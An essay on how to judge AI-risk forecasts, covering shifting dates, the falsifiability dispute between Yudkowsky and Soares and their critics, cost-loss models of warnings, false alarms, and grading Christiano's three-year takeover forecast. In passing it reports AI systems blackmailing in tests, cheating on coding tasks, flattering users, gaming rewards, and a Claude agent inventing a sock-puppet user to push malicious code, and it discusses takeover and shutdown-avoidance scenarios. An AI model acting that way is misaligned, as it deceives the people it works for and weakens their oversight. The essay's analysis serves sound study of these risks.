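*Why expect smarter-than-human AI to be developed any time soon?*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), repeats the joke that fusion power has been "twenty years away" for fifty years. The joke is a little unfair to physicists. If twenty years was their median estimate and the yearly chance of success was constant, the chance of fifty years without success was 0.5 to the power 2.5, or 18%, which is unlucky but doesn't prove bad faith. If they meant they were 90% sure of success within twenty years, the chance was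 0.3%.

A median date that keeps moving later isn't enough by itself to show that a forecaster made a mistake. It is more useful to track the probability the forecaster gives to a fixed date, such as "by the end of 2030". A forecaster who expects that probability to be lower next year, on average over everything that might happen, should lower it today. The same reasoning applies to dates that keep moving earlier. According to the website of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, the Metaculus community's date for the first truly general AI was 2049 as of 2021, 2037 as of 2022 and 2033 as of 2023. Two large revisions in the same direction could be a response to real surprises, but anyone who could have predicted the second should have made it a year earlier.

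Philosophers of science have long argued about when repairing a failed theory is legitimate. Karl Popper, in *Conjectures and Refutations* (1963), held that a theory is scientific only if some possible observation would contradict it. He admired Einstein's theory of gravity because it predicted how far the sun would bend starlight, and measurements during the 1919 eclipse could have refuted it. Popper thought Marx's theory of history was also testable at first, since it predicted what kind of revolution was coming. When the prediction failed, in his view, Marx's followers reinterpreted both the theory and the evidence to make them agree, which rescued the theory by making it impossible to test.

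Popper's rule is too blunt for most forecasts. A miss doesn't contradict a 70% forecast, and no finite wait can contradict "this will happen one day". Imre Lakatos, a younger colleague of Popper's, thought scientists were often right to keep a theory's core after a failure and change the assumptions around it. He judged the repaired theory by whether it predicted anything new and whether some of those predictions came true. If each repair only accounted for the latest failure, he called the research programme degenerating.

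One of his examples of success, Halley's comet, is also a good example of an honest change of date. Edmond Halley had expected the comet to return around the end of 1758. That November, the mathematician Alexis Clairaut announced that the pull of Jupiter and Saturn was making this orbit 618 days longer than the last one, so the comet would pass closest to the sun in mid-April 1759, give or take a month. It passed closest on 13 March. Clairaut calculated the delay from the same law of gravity Halley had used for his forecast, and he published the new date, with a margin of error, before he could know whether it was right.

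The pace multiplier that Kokotajlo and his colleagues apply to *AI 2027* has some of the same merit, because it gives new dates that anyone can check. But forecasters can make a multiplier fit any delay if they re-estimate it after every miss, so it deserves credit only if one multiplier, fixed in advance, gets several later dates roughly right. The group moved its medians later in 2025 and earlier in 2026, each time for stated reasons. This counts in its favor, because someone merely protecting a theory would only need to move them later.

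### Can anyone test a forecast of doom that has no date?

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares argue that AI companies can't control which goals their training methods produce, and that a superintelligent AI with goals of its own would kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing them. They don't say when this would happen, and on the book's website, where they distinguish easy calls from hard calls, they count the arrival date of dangerous AI as a hard one.

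The case for this is better than it may sound. A radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute might decay at any moment, yet the chance that it survives an hour is about one in a billion billion. Quirk, in *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, quotes the book's own example, an ice cube that will certainly melt although nobody can calculate the path of each molecule. Inventors, too, have often been right about what was possible and wrong about when. MIRI gives the example of Wilbur Wright, who told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away and flew two years later. (On the book's website the figure is a thousand years, so somebody has improved the story.)

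Quirk objects that the comparison with physics suggests the certainty of a natural law. People are sure that ice will melt because they have seen it happen so often, but nobody has seen a superintelligence do anything. Wright's mistake also supports only part of the argument, by suggesting that it may be easier to predict that superintelligence will arrive than to predict when. The history of flight has no bearing on the separate claim that superintelligence would kill everyone, which is about what a technology does once it exists.

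Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make the opposing case in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They founded Mechanize, a company that wants to automate work with AI, so they have an interest in the answer, but their main argument is a good one. They ask what Yudkowsky and Soares's theory implies about the systems that come before superintelligence, not for proof from superintelligence itself, and say that if it implies nothing, it is "functionally unfalsifiable". They also make what Lakatos would call a charge of degeneration, saying that Yudkowsky and Soares anticipated neither language models nor how easily companies would get them to behave in a friendly way, and then maintained that their theory had been compatible with both.

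The complaint, then, is less about missing dates than about missing expectations for what happens along the way. High confidence about an end point usually comes with some expectations of that kind. Someone who forecasts the climate of 2100 can't say what the weather will be next month, but it would be strange if she had no view about the climate of 2040.

Barnett and colleagues weaken their claim that Y&S's theory is untestable when they point out that millions of people use AI every day and rarely, if ever, catch it plotting to kill everyone, "as Y&S's theory would most naturally predict". If the theory does predict that people would catch AI doing this, it is testable and is doing badly. Their two criticisms are consistent only if they mean that the natural version has failed and that its defenders have retreated to another one.

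### The evidence from today's models

Barnett and colleagues list six kinds of evidence that Yudkowsky and Soares cite from existing systems, including blackmail in tests, cheating on coding tasks, flattery, and the chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". The book's online supplement presents these as what we would expect if AIs have alien drives. Barnett and colleagues reply that blackmail and antisemitism are all too human. They also object that Yudkowsky and Soares treat friendly behaviour as weak evidence because companies train models to look friendly. They say the same reasoning would suggest that a colleague who brings in home-made biscuits might be a poisoner.

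It can be fair to give good and bad behaviour different weight as evidence. Suppose a model with alien drives would misbehave in 1% of conversations and a model with good drives in 0.1%. A single friendly conversation is almost equally likely in both cases, so it is very weak evidence, whereas a single bad one favours alien drives by ten to one. But the friendly conversations add up. One bad conversation in 1,000 would favour good drives by more than 800 to one, while ten in 1,000 would favour alien drives by an even larger ratio. A list of bad cases therefore can't settle the question without the total number of conversations and a rate that each side committed to beforehand. Barnett and colleagues call the bad cases rare, but they don't say how rare their own theory requires them to be.

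Replies to the essay have mostly defended the idea that weak systems are a poor test. S.K., in *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, argues that no current AI could take over or survive without people, so one that tried would gain nothing. If so, both theories predict the absence of plots. S.K. also suggests that GPT-4o's preoccupation with spirals, which some Claude models share, may be a non-human drive. In the forum discussion of *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, one commenter argued that a logical argument about future systems doesn't need present-day examples, and complained that when researchers do produce examples, people dismiss them as artificial. Another thought alien drives were a distraction, because a superintelligent human with selfish aims would be dangerous enough.

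*Thoughts on likelihood of existential risks* concedes that the arguments for doom are unfalsifiable but denies that this makes them wrong, and concludes that much depends on a reader's prior beliefs. This is correct but incomplete. If two theories imply the same observations until the end, no earlier observation can favour either. Pessimists therefore can't be refuted before then, but nothing they have seen so far can justify near-certainty. The same is true of optimists, whose theory would be just as hard to test.

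The forum discussion also covered who deserves credit for foreseeing that AI would game its objectives. One commenter traced the idea to researchers unconnected with MIRI. In a 1998 experiment, a program learning to ride a simulated bicycle got rewards for moving towards a target and no penalty for moving away, so it rode in circles. The example is a fair reason not to credit Yudkowsky with a novel prediction, but it doesn't justify discounting the mechanism, because evidence for a theory is equally strong whoever thought of it first.

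### Predictions that would tell the two sides apart

Yudkowsky has tried to find such a prediction. In 2021 he and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who expects more gradual change, looked for events they disagreed about. They ended up betting on whether an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) gave his own probability as 8% and Yudkowsky's as at least 16%. He wrote that if he lost, he would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%, and his probability of a sudden takeoff from 30% to 50%.

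Yudkowsky won, and because he had given the event twice Christiano's probability, the evidence favours him by two to one, or one bit on a logarithmic scale. If no AI had managed it, Christiano would have gained only about an eighth of a bit (log₂ of 92 ÷ 84). Their forecasts are a good example of a test stated in advance, but the test had little to do with doom. Christiano called it mostly a test of one intuition about a field he had never worked in. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) adds that AI systems were already performing at about that level before the competition.

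A better question, which Yudkowsky and Christiano discussed but didn't settle, was whether the world economy will double within some four-year period (growth of about 19% a year) before any AI catastrophe. Yudkowsky thought this likelier in Christiano's picture of the future than in his own. Such growth would be evidence for gradual change, but if Yudkowsky is right, the bet can't pay out until it is too late to matter. They found no clear disagreement about anything that Yudkowsky considered very unlikely and that would be resolved soon enough.

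In *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report that the Forecasting Research Institute's sceptical and concerned groups both thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100. The arrival of very capable AI therefore can't show which group is right. They disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, with medians of 2045 for the concerned group and 2450 for the sceptics.

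One of their best questions for 2030 was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. The concerned group would worry less if years of progress went by without such a finding. The sceptics, who distrusted long theoretical arguments, would worry more if someone demonstrated these abilities. Both sides accepted in advance that the result could move them toward the other's view, though not by much. Near-term economic effects and most measures of capability, which people argue about constantly, were poor tests.

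The essay by Barnett and colleagues provides the basis for a more direct test. They expect AI to pass through a long middle stage in which systems can resist control in some circumstances, and people notice the problems and fix them. As evidence, they cite OpenAI's models from GPT-1 to GPT-5, which became far better at following instructions as the company patched one problem after another. Yudkowsky and Soares think such fixes work only while the AI is too weak to defeat them. Both sides could therefore forecast whether a fault that a company has fixed in one model will return, perhaps in a subtler form, in a more capable successor.

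Suppose the pessimists put the chance that a fixed fault returns at 70% and the optimists put it at 30%. Each fault that returns favours the pessimists by 2.3 to one, and three independent returns in a row favour them by nearly 13 to one. Each fix that lasts counts equally strongly the other way. The two sides would need to agree on what counts as the same fault, and on tests that the model can't recognise as tests. Even then, a long run of returning faults would support only the claim that fixes don't last, and would not show whether there is a point after which nobody gets another try.

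## What is a warning worth if its date is wrong?

Someone can lose faith in a forecaster's explanation after a missed date and still be glad they acted on the warning. Murphy's *What is a good forecast?* (1993) distinguishes three ways a forecast can be good. A forecast is consistent if it matches what the forecaster believes, has quality if it matches what happens, and has value if it helps people make better decisions. The Brier score and similar scores measure quality.

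Murphy added that a forecast's value doesn't rise in step with its quality, and that a forecast that scores better on a single measure of quality can even be less valuable. Suppose an attack on a hospital has a 5% chance of happening this year, and one forecaster says 0.5% while another says 30%. The 0.5% forecast is much closer to the true chance, with an expected Brier score of 0.05 against 0.11. But if the hospital ought to prepare for any risk above 1%, the 0.5% forecast leads it to do nothing, while the 30% forecast correctly leads it to prepare.

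### When preparing is worth the money

The hospital's 1% comes from the cost-loss model, which meteorologists have used since the early twentieth century. Preparing costs C whether or not the event happens. Being unprepared costs L if it does. If the probability of the event is p, doing nothing costs pL on average, so preparing is cheaper when

p > C ÷ L

Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* collects estimates of this ratio from real decisions. It was 0.02 to 0.05 for orchard owners, 0.01 to 0.12 for airlines deciding how much fuel to load, and 0.125 for councils gritting roads. A council that grits whenever the chance of ice is exactly 12.5% makes the right decision each time, even though it will find no ice on seven out of eight gritted nights.

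The cost of preparing for a dated warning depends on how many years the preparation lasts. In a hypothetical case, a researcher warns a hospital that AI agents will attack it this year, but the attack comes five years late. If the hospital prepares from the start, it pays for six years of preparation.

| What the hospital does | Cost if L is 100 times C | Cost if L is 3 times C |
|---|---|---|
| Prepares only in the year of the attack | C | C |
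| Prepares from the warning onwards | 6C | 6C |
| Ignores the warning | 100C | 3C |

With the date five years too early, the warning is still well worth heeding if an attack would cost 100C, but heeding it does more harm than good if an attack would cost 3C. A correct date would have helped in both cases.

The attack might also never come. Suppose the hospital would stop heeding the warning after ten years, and that the attack either comes in the sixth year, with probability p, or doesn't come at all. Heeding the warning costs 6C if the attack comes and 10C if it doesn't, for an expected cost of 10C − 4pC. Ignoring it has an expected cost of pL. If L is 100C, the hospital should heed the warning as long as p is above about 10%. If L is 3C, it should ignore the warning even if the attack is certain.

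In reality the hospital doesn't know which year to worry about. If it can stop and restart its preparations cheaply, it should prepare in any year when the hazard rate is above C ÷ L, which is 1% in the expensive case and 33% in the cheap one. A forecaster who names a single year hasn't given the hospital the yearly hazard rates it needs to do this.

Forecasters should give honest probabilities and let each reader apply her own threshold, rather than name early dates to be safe. An exaggerated forecast might suit a reader whose L is 100C, for whom one missed attack costs as much as 99 wasted years of preparation, but it would mislead a reader of the same forecast who would lose only 3C. Richardson found that a yes-or-no rain forecast was worthless to anyone whose C/L ratio was below 0.2 or above 0.6, while probabilities helped a much wider range of people.

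If L is enormous, as it is for human extinction, C ÷ L is close to zero, and the model seems to justify any precaution against a bad enough disaster. Part of the answer is that precautions don't always work. If one prevents the loss only a fraction e of the time, it is worth its cost only when p × e is above C ÷ L, and e may be tiny or even negative. Society also can't afford every precaution, so probabilities still matter for choosing between them. In addition, the basic model covers only average costs, while someone who couldn't survive a single bad year also cares how widely her losses could vary. Stephenson has worked out this variation for repeated forecasts.

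### The best forecaster for a given deadline

Readers also have different deadlines. In their simulation of products wearing out, Taggart and colleagues plotted each forecaster's error against the decision date, the date by which a user needs to know whether a product will have failed.

To read such a plot, a user finds her deadline on the horizontal axis and looks for the lowest line above it. Each line's height is one forecaster's average Brier score for the question "will it have failed by this date?" The CRPS combines the scores for all dates, including ones she may not care about.

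The forecaster who overestimated the last stage's length threefold has a lower line than his unbiased but less informed rival for deadlines up to about six and a half months, and a higher line beyond seven. He knows how long the first two stages will last, so he never expects a product to fail during them. About 82% of products are still in those stages at three months, but only about 5% are at nine months, when his mistake about the last stage affects nearly all his forecasts. A third forecaster, with the same information and no bias, has the lowest line at every date, so users need to choose between the first two only if no such forecaster is available.

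Someone who knows today's AI systems well but wrongly expects progress to stall could similarly give the best forecasts for next year and poor ones for 2035. But it takes many events to show this. With only one event, the scores depend almost entirely on whether it happens before or after the deadline. If the intrusion that Early, Middle and Sceptic forecast comes in mid-2028, Early's Brier score is 0.61 for a deadline at the end of 2027 and 0.03 for one a year later. Sceptic's score rises from less than 0.01 to 0.85.

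### Plans that are hard to reverse

Millner and Heyen (2017) describe Anna, whose organisation has to decide where to send its resources before a hurricane arrives on Friday. She has a forecast on Sunday but knows better ones will follow. The value of Sunday's forecast to her depends on how much the later ones will improve and how much it costs to change plans. An early warning does little damage if people can respond with cheap, reversible steps, such as making backups.

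A trainee radiologist wrote in The New Republic in 2024 that they knew at least a few people who had chosen other careers because of predictions like Hinton's. That year, the United States had its largest shortage of radiologists ever, and some centres had backlogs of months. The predictions probably didn't cause much of that shortage. Training takes ten or eleven years after college, so anyone they put off in college in 2016 would still have been in training in 2024. Those people's choices will reduce the number of qualified radiologists from about 2028 onwards.

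The students needed to know how many radiologists hospitals would want over the students' careers, which would start in the late 2020s. Hinton's five-year forecast was about the accuracy of software, and the five years ended before the students could have qualified. In 2023 he predicted that deep learning would match radiologists in another 10 or 15 years, which is roughly when someone starting medical school that year would finish training.

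### False alarms

Missed dates can also make people ignore later warnings. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) applies the cost-loss model to Aesop's shepherd boy. Six villagers each lose an hour's work, worth $10, when they run to help, and a wolf would kill perhaps three sheep worth $200 each. The ratio of cost to loss is 0.1, so the boy should shout whenever he thinks the chance of a wolf is at least 10%. Up to 90% of his warnings would then be false, but the villagers in the fable stopped coming after two or three false alarms.

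If people respond less to a service that often gives false alarms, it can pay to warn less often. Roulston and Smith begin with a simple case in which every forecast probability is equally common, protection costs almost nothing, and the share of people who respond equals the threshold for warning. If the threshold is x, the losses that warnings prevent are proportional to

x × (1 − x²) ÷ 2

The share of people who respond, x, multiplied by the chance that the event happens after a warning, is largest when x is 1 ÷ √3, or 58%, whereas the ordinary model would put the threshold near zero. Britain's Met Office used 60% for its early warnings of severe weather. But where confident forecasts are rare and people are very intolerant of false alarms, a higher threshold reduces costs by less than 5%, because it leaves so few warnings to heed. AI disasters are probably closer to this case, so keeping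 quiet until the evidence is strong would protect a forecaster's reputation without helping the public much.

Tornado warnings provide some of the best measurements. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* compares American tornadoes in areas where different shares of warnings were false alarms. Where that share is one standard deviation higher, expected deaths are 12 to 29% higher and expected injuries 14 to 32% higher. Warning time has an effect of about the same size, so giving people longer notice might not save any lives if it also means more false alarms.

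A warning can come too early even when the tornado arrives. *Tornado Warnings, Lead Times, and Tornado Casualties* (2008) found that warnings reduced injuries by over 40% at some lead times. Deaths fell most with 10 to 15 minutes' notice, but with longer notice there were more deaths than with no warning at all, possibly because people decide a warning was false if nothing happens soon.

Other evidence points the opposite way. *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) found that residents of the south-eastern United States thought tornado warnings were more accurate than they are. A county's actual false alarm rate didn't predict whether people took shelter, and those who believed false alarms were common were more likely to take shelter. The casualty figures deserve more weight than people's accounts of their own behaviour, but the disagreement makes the size of the effect uncertain.

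In Carnation, a Washington state town with a history of false evacuation sirens, a resident told Nautilus that she would now wait to find out whether an alarm was real, although she knew that waiting was probably wrong. Sirens and tornado warnings come from a single authority, while warnings about AI come from many people with different theories. One forecaster's missed date isn't evidence against another's theory, but the public may well trust both forecasters less because of it.

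### Warnings that come too late

A forecaster who expects an event later than it happens raises no false alarms. Nobody can show she was wrong until the event happens, and by then it may be too late to prepare. The AI researchers who expected no solution to a Millennium-level problem until the 2050s seemed to give everybody decades to prepare for machines capable of solving one, when less than two years were left.

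Late forecasts do the most harm when safeguards take years to build. Work has to start that many years before the risk becomes too high to accept, which can happen well before the median date. Lifland's median for an automated coder is January 2030, but he gives a 10% chance that one arrives before June 2027. If a safeguard takes two years to build, someone who plans around the median can start in January 2028. Someone who won't accept a 10% chance of being unprepared would have had to start in June 2025, more than a year before Lifland published those figures.

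### Christiano's three years

Christiano, who lost the Olympiad bet to Yudkowsky, opened the Hinton Lectures in Toronto on 9 November 2026 by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". By his definition, quoted in *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), a takeover means that AI systems with their own goals are in charge on Earth, and a person who wanted to stop them would be as powerless as one who tried to stop the US military. He put the chance at "something like a coin flip" if AI development continues as fast as possible.

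A week later, in an interview with Patel, *Paul Christiano* (2026), he said the next year carried "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and significantly more if companies take no precautions that slow them down. His alarm is new; Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) notes that he had long expected AI to take off fairly gradually and people to make it safe.

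Christiano's mechanism starts with models learning to game their grading. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, reports his example of a Claude agent that posted malicious code during a safety evaluation, then invented a second user to persuade the human maintainer to accept it. Christiano expects that AI could soon improve so quickly that people lose control of it. He also expects that companies would find it hard to slow down because rivals could steal their models and methods.

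According to *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026), better security would make slowing down easier, but the board member thinks it would take at least months, and possibly six to 12. If it takes six to 12 months and the 10% risk is spread evenly over the year, between half and all of that risk will have passed before the work is finished, even if companies start now. Waiting to see whether he is right about the date would use up the time needed to act on his warning.

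Judging him fairly in 2029 will be difficult because, if the takeover happens, there may be nobody free to give him credit. Nearly everyone who grades this forecast will therefore do so in a world where it failed, which is an extreme case of selection by outcome. A reader who wants a fair test should write down several things now.

One thing to score is whether AI takes over by the deadline of 9 November 2029. Christiano's definition of takeover excludes an agent that steals money and copies itself to other computers, and it excludes people who seize power with the help of obedient AI. His admirers shouldn't be able to count such cases as successes later.

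He gave no overall probability for the three years. A 10% risk each year would add up to 27%. To reach 50% after a first year at 10%, the risk would have to be about 25% in each of the next two. That fits his remark that much of the risk is further out, but the coin flip assumes full speed, while the 10% allows for some caution. He hopes that governments will slow AI down and says the risk would be "exceptionally high" even then, but that claim can't be scored without a number.

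Someone should also ask him what would count as slowing down and how much that would reduce the risk. He sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and its safety committee, and he wants companies to stop improving their training algorithms until their security is better. If they stop and no takeover follows, the warning will look like a false alarm whether or not the pause prevented one.

The steps before a takeover are easier to grade. Christiano gave "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within a year if companies don't slow down. In November 2027, if they haven't, that forecast will have a Brier score of 0.44 if superintelligence has arrived and 0.11 if it hasn't. The possible results in 2029 then call for different verdicts:

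| By November 2029 | Fair verdict |
|---|---|
| No slowdown; superintelligence arrives and people keep control of it | The coin flip scores as a miss, and the mechanism looks much weaker |
| No slowdown; superintelligence doesn't arrive | The coin flip scores as a miss, but the part of the mechanism about losing control is mostly untested |
| Companies or governments slow AI down | The coin flip is void; only an overall probability and the earlier steps can be scored |
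| Takeover | The forecast was right, if anyone can still say so |

Suppose a reader thinks Christiano's account is as likely to be right as a rival one that gives a takeover only a 1% chance in three years. One quiet year should lower her belief in his account only from 50% to about 47%. Three quiet years with AI development at full speed should lower it to 34%. Suppose also that his account gave people only a 20% chance of keeping control of superintelligence, while the rival gave them 99%. If superintelligence arrives and people keep control of it, her belief should fall from 50% to 17%.

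She should grade his advice separately from his forecast. If she thinks he exaggerates tenfold, she still puts the risk of a takeover over the next year at 1%, which justifies any precaution that would reliably prevent one and cost less than a hundredth of the loss it would cause. A halt to work on algorithms might not reliably prevent a takeover, and people disagree about its cost. She can write down now what she thinks a halt would cost, how much of the risk it would remove, and how likely a takeover would have to be for her to support it. In 2029 she can check those estimates, rather than treat the absence of a takeover as proof that the precaution was a waste.
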